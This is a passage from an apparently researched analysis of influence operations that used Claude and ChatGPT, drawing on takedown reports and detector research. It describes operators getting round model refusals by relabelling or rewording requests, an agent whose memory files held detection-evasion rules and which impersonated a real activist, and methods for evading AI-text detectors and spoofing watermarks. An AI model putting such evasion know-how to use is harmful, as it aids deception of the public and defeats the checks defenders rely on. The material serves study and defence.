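Operators filter style to hide that a model wrote the text, and they usually filter the message to hide who sponsored it. Malaysia Pulse, the fake news site attached to the Istanbul company's election platform, republished articles from Chinese and Russian state-aligned outlets, including Xinhua and Sputnik. It removed references to those outlets so that the articles looked like independent Malaysian journalism. It also took real Malaysian reports, had the model rewrite them several times and published them under invented names. Anthropic found that operators had deliberately prompted Claude to remove state attribution from the republished articles, so this is another case of filtering by instruction.

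An operator linked to Russian state media filtered out Claude's warnings that some claims in the operator's material were unverified. The operator told Claude to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed, so readers had no way to know that any claims had been flagged.

Operators can also make a claim look better sourced than it is. In the same set of cases, stories from a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova reappeared across several Russian and Moldovan outlets until they seemed independently confirmed. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one of the Iranian operations attributed false claims to Western research institutions such as RAND and Brookings.

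Some message filters keep out a subject. The ghost-written UN speeches could not mention the UAE, for example, and the tariff cartoons could not show China. Anthropic also found operators removing codenames and metadata (the hidden information in a file about who made it and when) before delivering their work. Anthropic does not say whether they did this by hand or with software.

Claude's refusals sometimes changed the message too. The coordinator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the coordinator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one fabricated dossier as material for political defamation, and the operator bargained for milder wording. An operation's published content may therefore be vaguer or milder than the operator's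 original request, and only the AI company can see the difference.

The original of a stripped article usually still exists, so people outside the AI company can compare the two versions. An investigator who finds the Xinhua version can show exactly what Malaysia Pulse took out. A dropped warning is much harder for outsiders to recover because it existed only in a private exchange with the model.

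### The shared agent in the MEK-aligned network

The network aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) combined most of these controls. Its members shared an AI agent they called "Viktor", which was built on Claude and could carry out tasks without someone directing each session. Each workspace had its own memory files, which kept instructions in force from one session to the next. According to Anthropic, the members updated these files over time with lists of banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways of avoiding detection. One member loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into the agent's memory as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse.

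Anthropic did not publish the banned words, so it is unclear whether they were meant to hide the use of AI, hide the MEK or enforce a political line. The network's output gives some hints. Its first Instagram posts avoided naming the MEK, which made them look like neutral news. For articles promoting the ten-point plan of Maryam Rajavi, the movement's leader, the network made talking avatars that looked like ordinary Iranians and concealed that they were AI-generated.

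Most of the output also replaced "Woman, Life, Freedom", the slogan of Iran's 2022 protests, with the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". This undermined the effort to look neutral, because a reader who knew Iranian opposition politics could have recognised the group by its slogan even without its name.

The network's most intrusive work was impersonating a real activist. An operator had the agent clone the activist's personal Telegram account and told it in Persian that it was now that person. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his writing style, and the operator then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware that the account was AI-assisted.

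The network then analysed roughly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. It also collected material from over 500 social media channels and sorted individuals by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. The impersonation accounts once sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time.

An operator can give an invented persona any style, but here the agent had to match a real man's writing well enough to satisfy people who knew him. Anthropic describes Claude learning from the man's own posts, but doesn't describe any later step that compared replies with those posts before the replies went out.

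People also reviewed the network's work, through a chain of correctors, managers and an approving committee. At least four of the people running the campaign worked for official media of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the MEK's political front, and members often used the phrase "per our contract". Anthropic thought central direction was likely but could not verify how much control there was.

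It is also unclear which content the committee saw. A committee can approve an article or a broadcast, but it could hardly approve every reply in a live chat. The network probably had to rely on the agent's instructions to control those replies, where a mistake could do the most harm to the people chatting with it.

### Has anyone documented a separate automated check?

Reports often call all of this "filtering", so readers may assume that the operators used software to inspect their output. The table shows what the reports document for each operation. A dash means that they describe nothing of that kind.

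| Operation | Instruction to the model | Human edit or approval | Removed by unknown means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Invented personas | – | – |
| CopyCop | Political slant | – | – |
| Trolling Stone | Meet Meta's guidelines | – | Em-dashes |
| No Bell | No em-dashes; human journalist's style | Manager's edits | Em-dashes |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | No typical AI formatting | – | – |
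| International Burke Institute | No signs of a Russian author | – | – |
| Malaysia Pulse | No state attribution | – | – |
| Russian state media | No "unverified" warnings | Newsroom editing | – |
| MEK-aligned network | Banned words; approved sources | Correctors, managers and a committee | – |

The table has no column for automated checks because Anthropic, OpenAI and Recorded Future don't describe a fully separate automated consistency check in any of these cases. The closest thing to one is the MEK-aligned network's banned-word list, but the agent read that list as an instruction before writing. The agent may also have reviewed its own drafts, but that would not have been a separate check because the same system wrote the text.

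Anthropic's report describes two practices that resemble filtering before posting. The operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to write rubrics for scoring its employees' articles. The operators scored the articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and continued. The scoring systematically checked content against rules, but its purpose was to manage employees, and Anthropic doesn't say that a low score kept an article from being published.

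The other case comes from espionage. A Chinese operation was trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed groups in Syria. The person running it, who did not speak Arabic, had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert and check the recruitment messages for dialect, military terms and the target's likely reaction. Claude reviewed deceptive text in a separate role, but a person seems to have requested each review, and Anthropic mentions no program that held back messages that failed. An influence operation could use the same method, since it needs only a second request to a model.

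The lack of documented checks is weak evidence that operators don't use them. A short program that searches for forbidden phrases can run on the operator's own computer, where no AI company would see it unless the operator had asked a model to write the code. Outside researchers see only the text that got through. There is better evidence that CopyCop didn't use a check, since a search for the most obvious leftover phrases would have caught many of its leaks, and it was still publishing them in 2025. The Bangladeshi operation also had good reason to use a check, because it ran with so little human attention. Anthropic describes the operation's software in some detail, from the fixed batches to the scheduled uploads, but mentions no step that inspected the stories before upload.

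## Where do people still check and direct the work?

The published reports describe checks by people but no separate automated check. What those people look at varies widely. In one Russian operation, a manager sent back edits to particular articles. In a campaign aimed at Argentina, written instructions set the number of posts each fake account had to publish every day. Some superiors may see only a periodic report in which the people running a campaign describe their own success.

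### Editing article by article

The clearest example of a person correcting a model's text is from No Bell, the probably Russian operation that placed articles about African politics on news sites. Its user mostly wrote to ChatGPT in English but sometimes pasted in instructions written in Russian, which the user attributed to a manager. According to OpenAI, the manager used them to correct certain articles and comment on them in detail.

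Some of the content called for political judgement, because a model can write an article fluently but somebody has to decide that a campaign praising Russia needs it. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the point was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. Others accused the German arms maker Rheinmetall of using a South African subsidiary to get around export controls.

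The same user also generated social media posts, but OpenAI mentions the manager's edits only for articles. The articles did better than the posts. They appeared on real African news sites, which is why OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Four. Of the operation's Facebook pages, one had about 3,000 followers and three newer ones had almost none. Editing may have helped the articles, but OpenAI did not compare edited articles with unedited ones or say how many the manager read.

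At the Russian state-media outlets, newsroom staff supervised the work. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users passed Claude's output to RIA Novosti, RT and several regional editions of Sputnik. It compared Claude's role to that of a sub-editor, who tidies copy and writes headlines before a story runs. One user, a contractor, had Claude turn material from Telegram channels into articles in Latin American Spanish, under the editorial oversight of a presenter and producer at Sputnik Mundo. Another user, the former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn Moldovan news, polling data and opposition social media posts into Russian-language articles.

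Professional editing did not ensure that the content was true. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. A false story can pass if an editor mainly checks whether it suits the outlet.

It is hard to tell how much of this copy a second person read. Anthropic writes that the users sent finished content straight to production, but also that Claude worked inside a professionally edited process. One Sputnik Africa post on X matched Claude's text exactly, but an editor may still have read it and approved it unchanged. RIA Novosti ran headlines with slight variations, which is better evidence of a human editor, though a second request to a model could produce the same differences. Anthropic could not determine what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

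### Controlling the writers

The coordinator of the radio operation in the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, chose the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts. The coordinator also managed employees. The Wagner Group created and funded the station, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017, according to an All Eyes on Wagner investigation that Anthropic cites.

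Claude also drafted job descriptions, a procedure for dismissing staff after three strikes, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent".

Together with the scoring of employees' articles, such rules let a manager control content without correcting every script. Journalists who know they could lose their jobs over a low political score have a strong reason to follow the political line. But a score given after broadcast comes too late to fix that day's item. Anthropic did not publish the scoring criteria or say how many people lost their jobs, so it is unclear how strictly the coordinator applied the criteria. Anthropic inferred from the reused templates and standing instructions that most of the planning happened before anyone typed a prompt, so its records probably show only part of the supervision.

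The staff of Trolling Stone, a campaign that defended the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev after his arrest in Argentina, were much more scattered. OpenAI traced parts of it to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and thought other activity probably came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The activity in Pakistan was linked to someone who did such work for hire.

The user in Pakistan once asked ChatGPT for help carrying out instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day and the user to send daily progress updates. Another time, a Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate different instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. Those instructions also set an expected number of posts per day. The team lacked a common language, so some of its management messages went through ChatGPT, where OpenAI could read them.

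A quota lets a manager check the work by counting posts. OpenAI does not say how many accounts the campaign ran, but at 20 posts a day each, 10 accounts would produce 200 posts a day. Reviewing those at 30 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes. For 100 accounts, it would take almost 17 hours.

Some comments look as if nobody had considered where they would appear. Two Instagram accounts commented about Rudnev under a Rolling Stone Argentina picture of a musician, and someone replied "eh????" to one of them. But the campaign was trolling the magazine over an article about Rudnev, so the irrelevance may have been deliberate.

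OpenAI found that a Russian-speaking user had edited at least one of the same campaign's articles in ChatGPT the day before publication. The article claimed to refute the magazine's reporting and carried the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. Once it was published, some of the campaign's comments cited it as evidence against the magazine. Operators have reason to spend more time on an article that many comments will cite than on any one of those comments.

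### Reporting to superiors

The largest workforce in these cases belonged to "cyber special operations", a term used by a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports. One report claimed that 300 operators worked in the user's province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. From these reports, OpenAI inferred that there were at least several hundred operators in total.

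A monthly report claimed that the teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, and the reports described AI helping with monitoring, translation and content. But much of the work involved more than writing. The user described operators filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, and plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

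One campaign shows that a model's refusal may matter little when people are directing the work. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The draft plan had six themes, including complaints about immigration and the cost of living, and anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, covering every theme except Inner Mongolia.

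The report named hashtags that the operators had launched. OpenAI used one, meaning "right-wing symbiont", to find matching posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. In November, similar posts appeared with a more idiomatic Japanese version of the phrase. One YouTube channel had used both versions with the same video, which suggested that the same operators had updated the wording. A person or a tool seems to have caught the language error, but only after publication.

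According to another of the user's updates, the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. Because the unit reported this unflattering figure about itself, the figure may be more reliable than the unit's claims of success. But OpenAI could not check it, and some of those shares could have come from the unit's own accounts.

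Other claims in the reports could be partly checked. The user described operators spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had already reported such material circulating in August 2023. The user also claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up. OpenAI could not prove or disprove all such claims but warned against taking them lightly.

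Several other Chinese teams wrote reports of this kind. The operators of Sneer Review, a probably Chinese campaign that OpenAI exposed in June 2025, used ChatGPT to write a performance review explaining how they had set up and run it. The accounts' public behaviour closely matched the procedures in the review. According to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the team behind the anti-tariff cartoons also had its work reports edited. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes the data-centre team's report on Facebook, which set out a plan to combine ordinary posts with paid advertising and to test different topics and formats.

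### Two campaigns that got further

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that also used ChatGPT for internal reports, a Russian one it called Dark Clark and an Iranian one it called Bogus Bylines.

Dark Clark's operators mostly used ChatGPT to write to unidentified superiors. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), generating fake material made up less than half of the workload. People in Latin America produced much of the campaign's published content. They worked for the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on relations between India and the region. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026), the operators used an invented woman, "Mia Clark", to hire, pay and direct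 the researchers. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research.

The available evidence suggests that the researchers did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI learned about the arrangement from reports that discussed wage scales and decisions on hiring and firing (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). These details convinced OpenAI that the operators probably controlled the centre.

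The operatives also exaggerated in their reports, sometimes taking credit for events they had not caused, according to NPR. But one of their strangest claims had outside support. They said they had posed as education officials in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event at a school. A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

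OpenAI rated Dark Clark in Category Five because of the politician's response. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. Other fakes also drew official attention. Johnson describes a fabricated recording, released during protests in Bolivia, in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The government issued a denial, which shows that officials noticed the claim but not how many people believed it.

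The Bogus Bylines operation used seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or republished under the false names between July 2025 and October 2026, across roughly a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though follower counts are a poor measure of how many people read any one article. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a company running campaigns for clients, but could not identify the company.

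OpenAI put Bogus Bylines in Category Four. No Bell and Trolling Stone had already reached the low end of that category, so only Dark Clark ranked above OpenAI's earlier cases. Both October campaigns were still unusual because, as Johnson points out, few of the campaigns OpenAI rates rise above Category One or Two.

Editors at real publications could also have stopped the Iranian articles. NPR cites an NBC News finding that Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers. The publication has since removed their author pages. Another persona posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in a community section where staff do not review posts before publication. The operators therefore persuaded fewer editors than the number of placed articles suggests.

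### Does closer supervision bring more reach?

The table compares what people checked or directed in each operation with how far its content spread.

| Operation | What people checked or directed | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| No Bell | Edits to some articles | Four (low end) |
| Russian state media | Newsroom editing | Not rated |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | Topics, talking points and scores for employees' articles | Four |
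| Trolling Stone | Posting quotas, daily updates and at least one edited article | Four (low end) |
| "Cyber special operations" | Campaign plans and status reports | Not rated |
| Dark Clark | Hired researchers' work; reports to a superior | Five |
| Bogus Bylines | Articles and pitches; internal reports | Four |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Little oversight after set-up | Three |

Campaigns that people supervise more closely do not reliably get higher ratings. The MEK-aligned network had a committee to approve content but was rated only Category Two. The Bangladeshi operation, which one person had largely automated, was rated one category higher. Trolling Stone got its rating for articles on Argentinian news sites, while its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions each.

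How an operation distributes its content seems to matter more. NPR reports that OpenAI compared the campaigns mentioned by the October accounts and found that stories planted in established media reached more people than posts from fake accounts. Planting stories can take a lot of work by people. In the radio operation, Anthropic found that the operators got material onto the Central African national broadcaster by offering places on SputnikPro, a Russian state training programme for foreign journalists, in exchange for airtime.

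An accidental comparison in OpenAI's February report supports the same conclusion. OpenAI matched six tweets to one prompt by a user linked to Rybar, a large Russian Telegram network. The most popular got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827. The sample is very small and the tweets' wording differed, but better editing would hardly have closed that gap.

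Anthropic also found, in the same report as its influence cases, that AI autonomy increased the speed and scale of cyberattacks, but that the harm depended on many other things. Some of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

### What review costs an operator

Human reviewers can catch mistakes that would expose a campaign, keep content consistent with a political line, and make articles acceptable to editors. The takedown reports provide little direct evidence of how well reviewers do this, because they show errors that reached the public but rarely the drafts that a reviewer stopped. OpenAI could read the No Bell manager's feedback but did not publish examples of articles before and after the changes.

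The effect of operator review on volume is easier to see, at least roughly. Bogus Bylines placed about six articles a month under its invented names, including republished copies, while the automated French and Bangladeshi operations produced hundreds or thousands of stories. Review explains only part of this difference, because writing pitches and waiting for editors also took time.

Supervision also produces records. Staff whose boss wants daily updates may turn to a chatbot for help writing them. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that Dark Clark's operatives, like many office workers, were looking for a shortcut, but "in this case it helped get them caught".

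Paperwork can also leak without any AI company's involvement. In February 2026, INPACT (the organisation behind All Eyes on Wagner) and several media partners examined 74 documents about Politology, the former influence branch of the Wagner Group. Lautman writes that the investigation identified more than 60 Russian operatives and reported that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over the network. INPACT's *Breached* (2026) describes the "drastic measures" Russia took to secure its influence operations. INPACT learned of these measures through another hack.

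Expense records can also be useful evidence. In July 2026, INPACT reported on Politology's use of ChatGPT and Claude in the Central African Republic. Its researchers had found subscription invoices tied to a coordinator there, according to Lautman. Anthropic later linked the radio operation's coordinator to the same network. An opposition platform in the country called for an investigation after Anthropic published its findings, according to Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026).

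Politology may also be connected to Dark Clark. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, and claimed credit for activities that others had attributed to it. But Lautman notes that OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both. Because the reports exaggerated so much, a claim of credit is weak evidence of who did the work.

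These records let investigators describe a campaign with managers, staff and monthly reports far more fully than one run by a single person who reports to nobody. The published cases may therefore make influence work look more bureaucratic than it usually is. Operators who work alone can still leave evidence. The Bangladeshi operator wrote in internal communications that "no one knows the news is fake", which Anthropic could quote as proof of intent.

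None of the reports gives the share of posts that a person read before publication, how long reviewers spent on each post, or how many drafts they rejected. An AI company can sometimes compare its model's output with the published version, but an exact match could mean either that someone carefully approved the text or that no one reviewed it.

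## Can the text alone give a campaign away?

Investigators outside the AI company usually have only the published posts to work from. A few posts contain a leaked refusal, but for the rest, investigators have to look for statistical traces of machine writing. Detection software has become very good at this on long passages of plain AI text, but it is much less reliable on the short posts that many campaigns produce. Even a correct detection shows only that a machine wrote the text.

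### How detectors work

A trained classifier learns from many examples of human and AI writing. It gives each new text a score, and its operator sets the score above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing by mistake. The classifier may do badly on languages, topics or AI models that its examples did not cover. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way, as did an early OpenAI detector built on the language model RoBERTa.

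A statistical detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model. These models write by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and mostly choosing likely ones, whereas people make more surprising choices. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured predictability with the average

−(1/N) Σ log P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

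where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gave to token dᵢ after reading the ones before it. A low value means that the text was predictable. Perplexity, a term that often comes up in this field, is the exponential of this average. In their main collection of Czech texts, human writing averaged 3.30 and GPT-4o's imitations averaged 2.14. But Czech Wikipedia articles written by people averaged only 2.40, so a cut-off halfway between the first two figures would flag most of those as well.

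A watermark is a pattern that the AI company builds into the text as the model writes it. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular scheme in which a secret rule sorts the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list, based on the preceding text. The model favours green tokens, and the detector counts them.

Suppose half of all words are green at each step and the watermarked model picks a green one 75% of the time. A 200-word article from the model would have about 150 green words, compared with about 100 in a human article, and a human article would almost never reach 150 by chance. A 25-word post from the model would have about 19 green words, compared with 12 or 13 in a human post. About 7 in 1,000 human posts would reach 19 by chance, which is too many for a platform that checks millions of posts.

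A watermark also exists only if the company adds one, and an operator running an open-weight model can leave it out. Finding a watermark doesn't prove that a model wrote the text, either. Sadasivan's team showed that an outsider can work out the watermark's pattern by querying the model many times, then write text that a detector wrongly attributes to the model.

### Short, edited and translated posts

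Researchers often report a detector's accuracy as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every AI text above every human text has an AUROC of 1.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) found that AI-generated messages are easier to detect when they are longer. They collected 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages and had two open-weight models write what the same user might have said at the same point in the conversation. Their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those over 150. Binoculars, a statistical detector that compares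 the predictions of two language models, rose from 0.62 to 0.78 across the same length ranges.

Many campaign posts are short. The Philippine company Comm&Sense typically ordered comments of no more than ten words. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) excluded LinkedIn posts of fewer than 50 words because its detector needed more text than that.

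Editing causes a different problem, because the text then has two authors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before modern chatbots. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 64% of them after an AI model had lightly edited them. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 38%. Whether these count as errors depends on whether the detector is meant to find any use of AI or only text that AI wrote. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) warns that detectors may also flag Arabic that people wrote themselves and then polished with AI.

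Translation makes authorship even harder to judge from the text. The data-centre team wrote its prompts in Chinese and asked for English, so the English came from a model. An honest user who drafts a post in Chinese and has a chatbot translate it will publish the same kind of English. Detectors are also weaker in other languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that the newest version of Pangram caught 71% of one set of non-English AI texts and an open detector caught 36%. Trokhymovych's best classifier had an AUROC of only 0.73 in Chinese, against at least 0.93 in each of the other 16 languages. There is less direct evidence about translated posts. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested only English and left translation to future work.

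### How accurate are detectors now?

Published results on detecting AI-written text range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors, while open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. Their samples ranged from novel extracts of about 1,000 words to passages of under 50 words, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The news site The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates stayed mostly below 1% even on short texts, but that two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, did poorly on very short ones.

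GPTZero did far worse when Dawkins and her co-authors changed how the AI wrote. They had several models write tweets on 11 controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. Some were ordinary models, and others they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on real tweets. Epoch AI, a research group, ran a similar comparison with three more recent models. It asked them to write 500-word passages, either from a simple request or in the style of a particular author.

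| Test | Who or what wrote the AI text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dawkins and colleagues, English tweets | Ordinary GPT-4o | GPTZero was right 94.5% of the time |
| Dawkins and colleagues, English tweets | GPT-4o fine-tuned on real tweets | GPTZero was right 49.4% of the time |
| Trokhymovych and colleagues, Reddit and Telegram | Models imitating particular users | AUROC of 0.97 for the best classifier |
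| Trokhymovych and colleagues, single tweets | Real bots from the fox8 network | AUROC of 0.72 for the best classifier |
| Epoch AI, 500-word passages | Three recent models, simple request | Commercial detectors missed 0–1% |
| Epoch AI, 500-word passages | The same models, imitating an author | Commercial detectors missed 10–18% |

Human readers did not do well either, correctly sorting 61% of tweets when the AI examples came from ordinary GPT-4o and 54% when they came from the fine-tuned version.

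The classifier that scored 0.97 on Trokhymovych's own data had been trained on messages made in the same way. It did much worse on text from an unfamiliar source, fox8, a network of cryptocurrency bots that Yang and Menczer found in 2023. Defenders constantly have to classify text from unfamiliar sources, so the lower score is a better guide to how the classifier would perform against a real campaign. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024), which collected 472,097 social media texts in 22 languages, likewise found that a detector's performance depended on which platform its training examples came from.

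Another test used replies on X. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) reports that its best classifier had a macro F1 score of 0.73 in German and 0.70 in English. Macro F1 averages performance on human and AI text, and a perfect score is 1.

Most of the social media tests used models that are well behind the best available. Trokhymovych's team found that text from the larger of its two models was harder to detect, and warned that detectors need constant retraining. Detection may therefore be harder now than it was in these tests.

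### Wrongly flagged writers

False positives affect some writers more than others. Al Ali's team recounts the best-known test, in which Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans'. About a fifth of the exam essays were flagged by all seven. Those essays were unusually predictable, probably because writers with a smaller vocabulary have fewer words to choose from.

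Newer results are more mixed. Al Ali's team found that text by non-native writers of Czech was less predictable than text by native ones. Grammar mistakes make text harder for a language model to predict, and Czech's many word endings create more chances for them. The team tested three types of detector and found no systematic bias against non-native writers, although it compared most of the non-native writers with native schoolchildren.

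*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers from an editing company's archive. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised one detector's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. The study shows that many detectors respond to style even when the author stays the same. It doesn't show bias against non-native writers, because it had no comparison group of native writers.

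Binoculars flagged almost none of those manuscripts, but a detector can avoid false positives by flagging very little. Binoculars was right only 57% of the time on tweets by ordinary GPT-4o, in a test where guessing would score 50%.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Nearly all social media posts are shorter than that. Immigrants posting in a second language could therefore be among those most likely to be mistaken for foreign operators.

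### A mathematical limit

Some of these failures may be unavoidable. Sadasivan's team proved a limit on how well any detector can do when it judges a text by its words alone. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text:

TV = max |P_human(E) − P_machine(E)|

Here E is any set of texts, such as all posts a detector would flag. P_human(E) is the chance that a human text falls in that set, and P_machine(E) is the same for an AI text. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any E. It is 0 if people and the model write in exactly the same way, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

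If TV is 0.1, no rule can flag AI posts more than 10 percentage points more often than it flags human ones. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts can then catch at most 11% of AI posts. Averaging over all possible false positive rates gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. Sadasivan's team argued that TV may shrink as models improve or as people train them to imitate particular groups.

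Nobody can measure TV exactly for real language, but a detector's results give a rough minimum. TV is at least the share of AI texts the detector catches minus the share of human texts it wrongly flags. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 plain AI passages and flagged none of the 495 human ones, so TV must be close to 1 for texts of that kind.

Dawkins and her co-authors trained a classifier on examples from the same fine-tuned model they were testing, and it was right 71.6% of the time on an equal mix of human and AI tweets. By the same reasoning, this implies a gap of about 43 points, and with TV = 0.43 the limit on AUROC is about 0.84. The tweets therefore still contained usable traces of AI writing. GPTZero missed them because it had not learned to recognize that model's writing, and a defender facing a private model would have the same difficulty.

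### Pooling posts from one account

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that investigators rarely have to judge a single post, since an account may have hundreds. If its posts are independent samples, the distance between a human collection and a machine collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows, as long as TV for one post is not zero. The number of posts needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it.

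To see how pooling works, suppose detector scores for human and AI posts follow two bell curves of the same width, and AI posts score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. For one post, AUROC is Φ(0.2/√2), or about 0.56, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging the scores of 100 independent posts makes the random variation 10 times smaller, so the gap becomes 2 standard deviations and AUROC rises to Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92.

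But the scores of one person's posts are correlated. Someone who always writes formally may get a high score every time, and collecting more of their posts will not correct the error. If the scores of any two posts on an account have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the average over 100 posts is (1 + 99 × 0.05)/100, or 0.0595 of the variance for one post, compared with 0.01 if the posts were independent. The gap is then only 0.82 standard deviations, and AUROC falls to about 0.72.

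| Posts averaged | AUROC if independent | AUROC with a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | Almost 1 | 0.73 |

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of posts could not raise AUROC above about 0.74. Chakraborty's team extended its result to related samples, which require a larger collection. But that extension assumes the samples fall into independent groups, and the posts on a personal account all share an author.

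Pooling worked well in the one test on real bots. Trokhymovych's team averaged the scores of each fox8 account's posts. One classifier's AUROC rose from 0.72 on single posts to about 0.97 with 20 posts per account, and to 0.99 with all of them. The bell-curve model predicts more than 0.99 from 20 posts if the posts are independent. By a rough calculation, a correlation of about 0.05 between posts would explain the shortfall.

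The starting point, 0.72 on a single post, was much better than the 0.56 in the worked example. Trokhymovych's team cautions that the fox8 bots were easy to detect. They date from before AI writing became as good as it is now, and Yang and Menczer had found them because they revealed themselves. An account that mixes AI posts with human ones would also be harder to catch, since the human posts lower its average.

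### Paraphrasing, and searching stored text

Early detectors were easy to defeat. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a model that reworded whole paragraphs while largely keeping their meaning. They tested it against detectors including DetectGPT, which checks whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a text than to slightly altered versions of it. DetectGPT caught 70.3% of passages written by GPT-2 XL, a small older model, but only 4.6% after paraphrasing. The detection rate for watermarked passages fell from 100% to 57.2%. Both detectors were set to wrongly flag 1% of human text.

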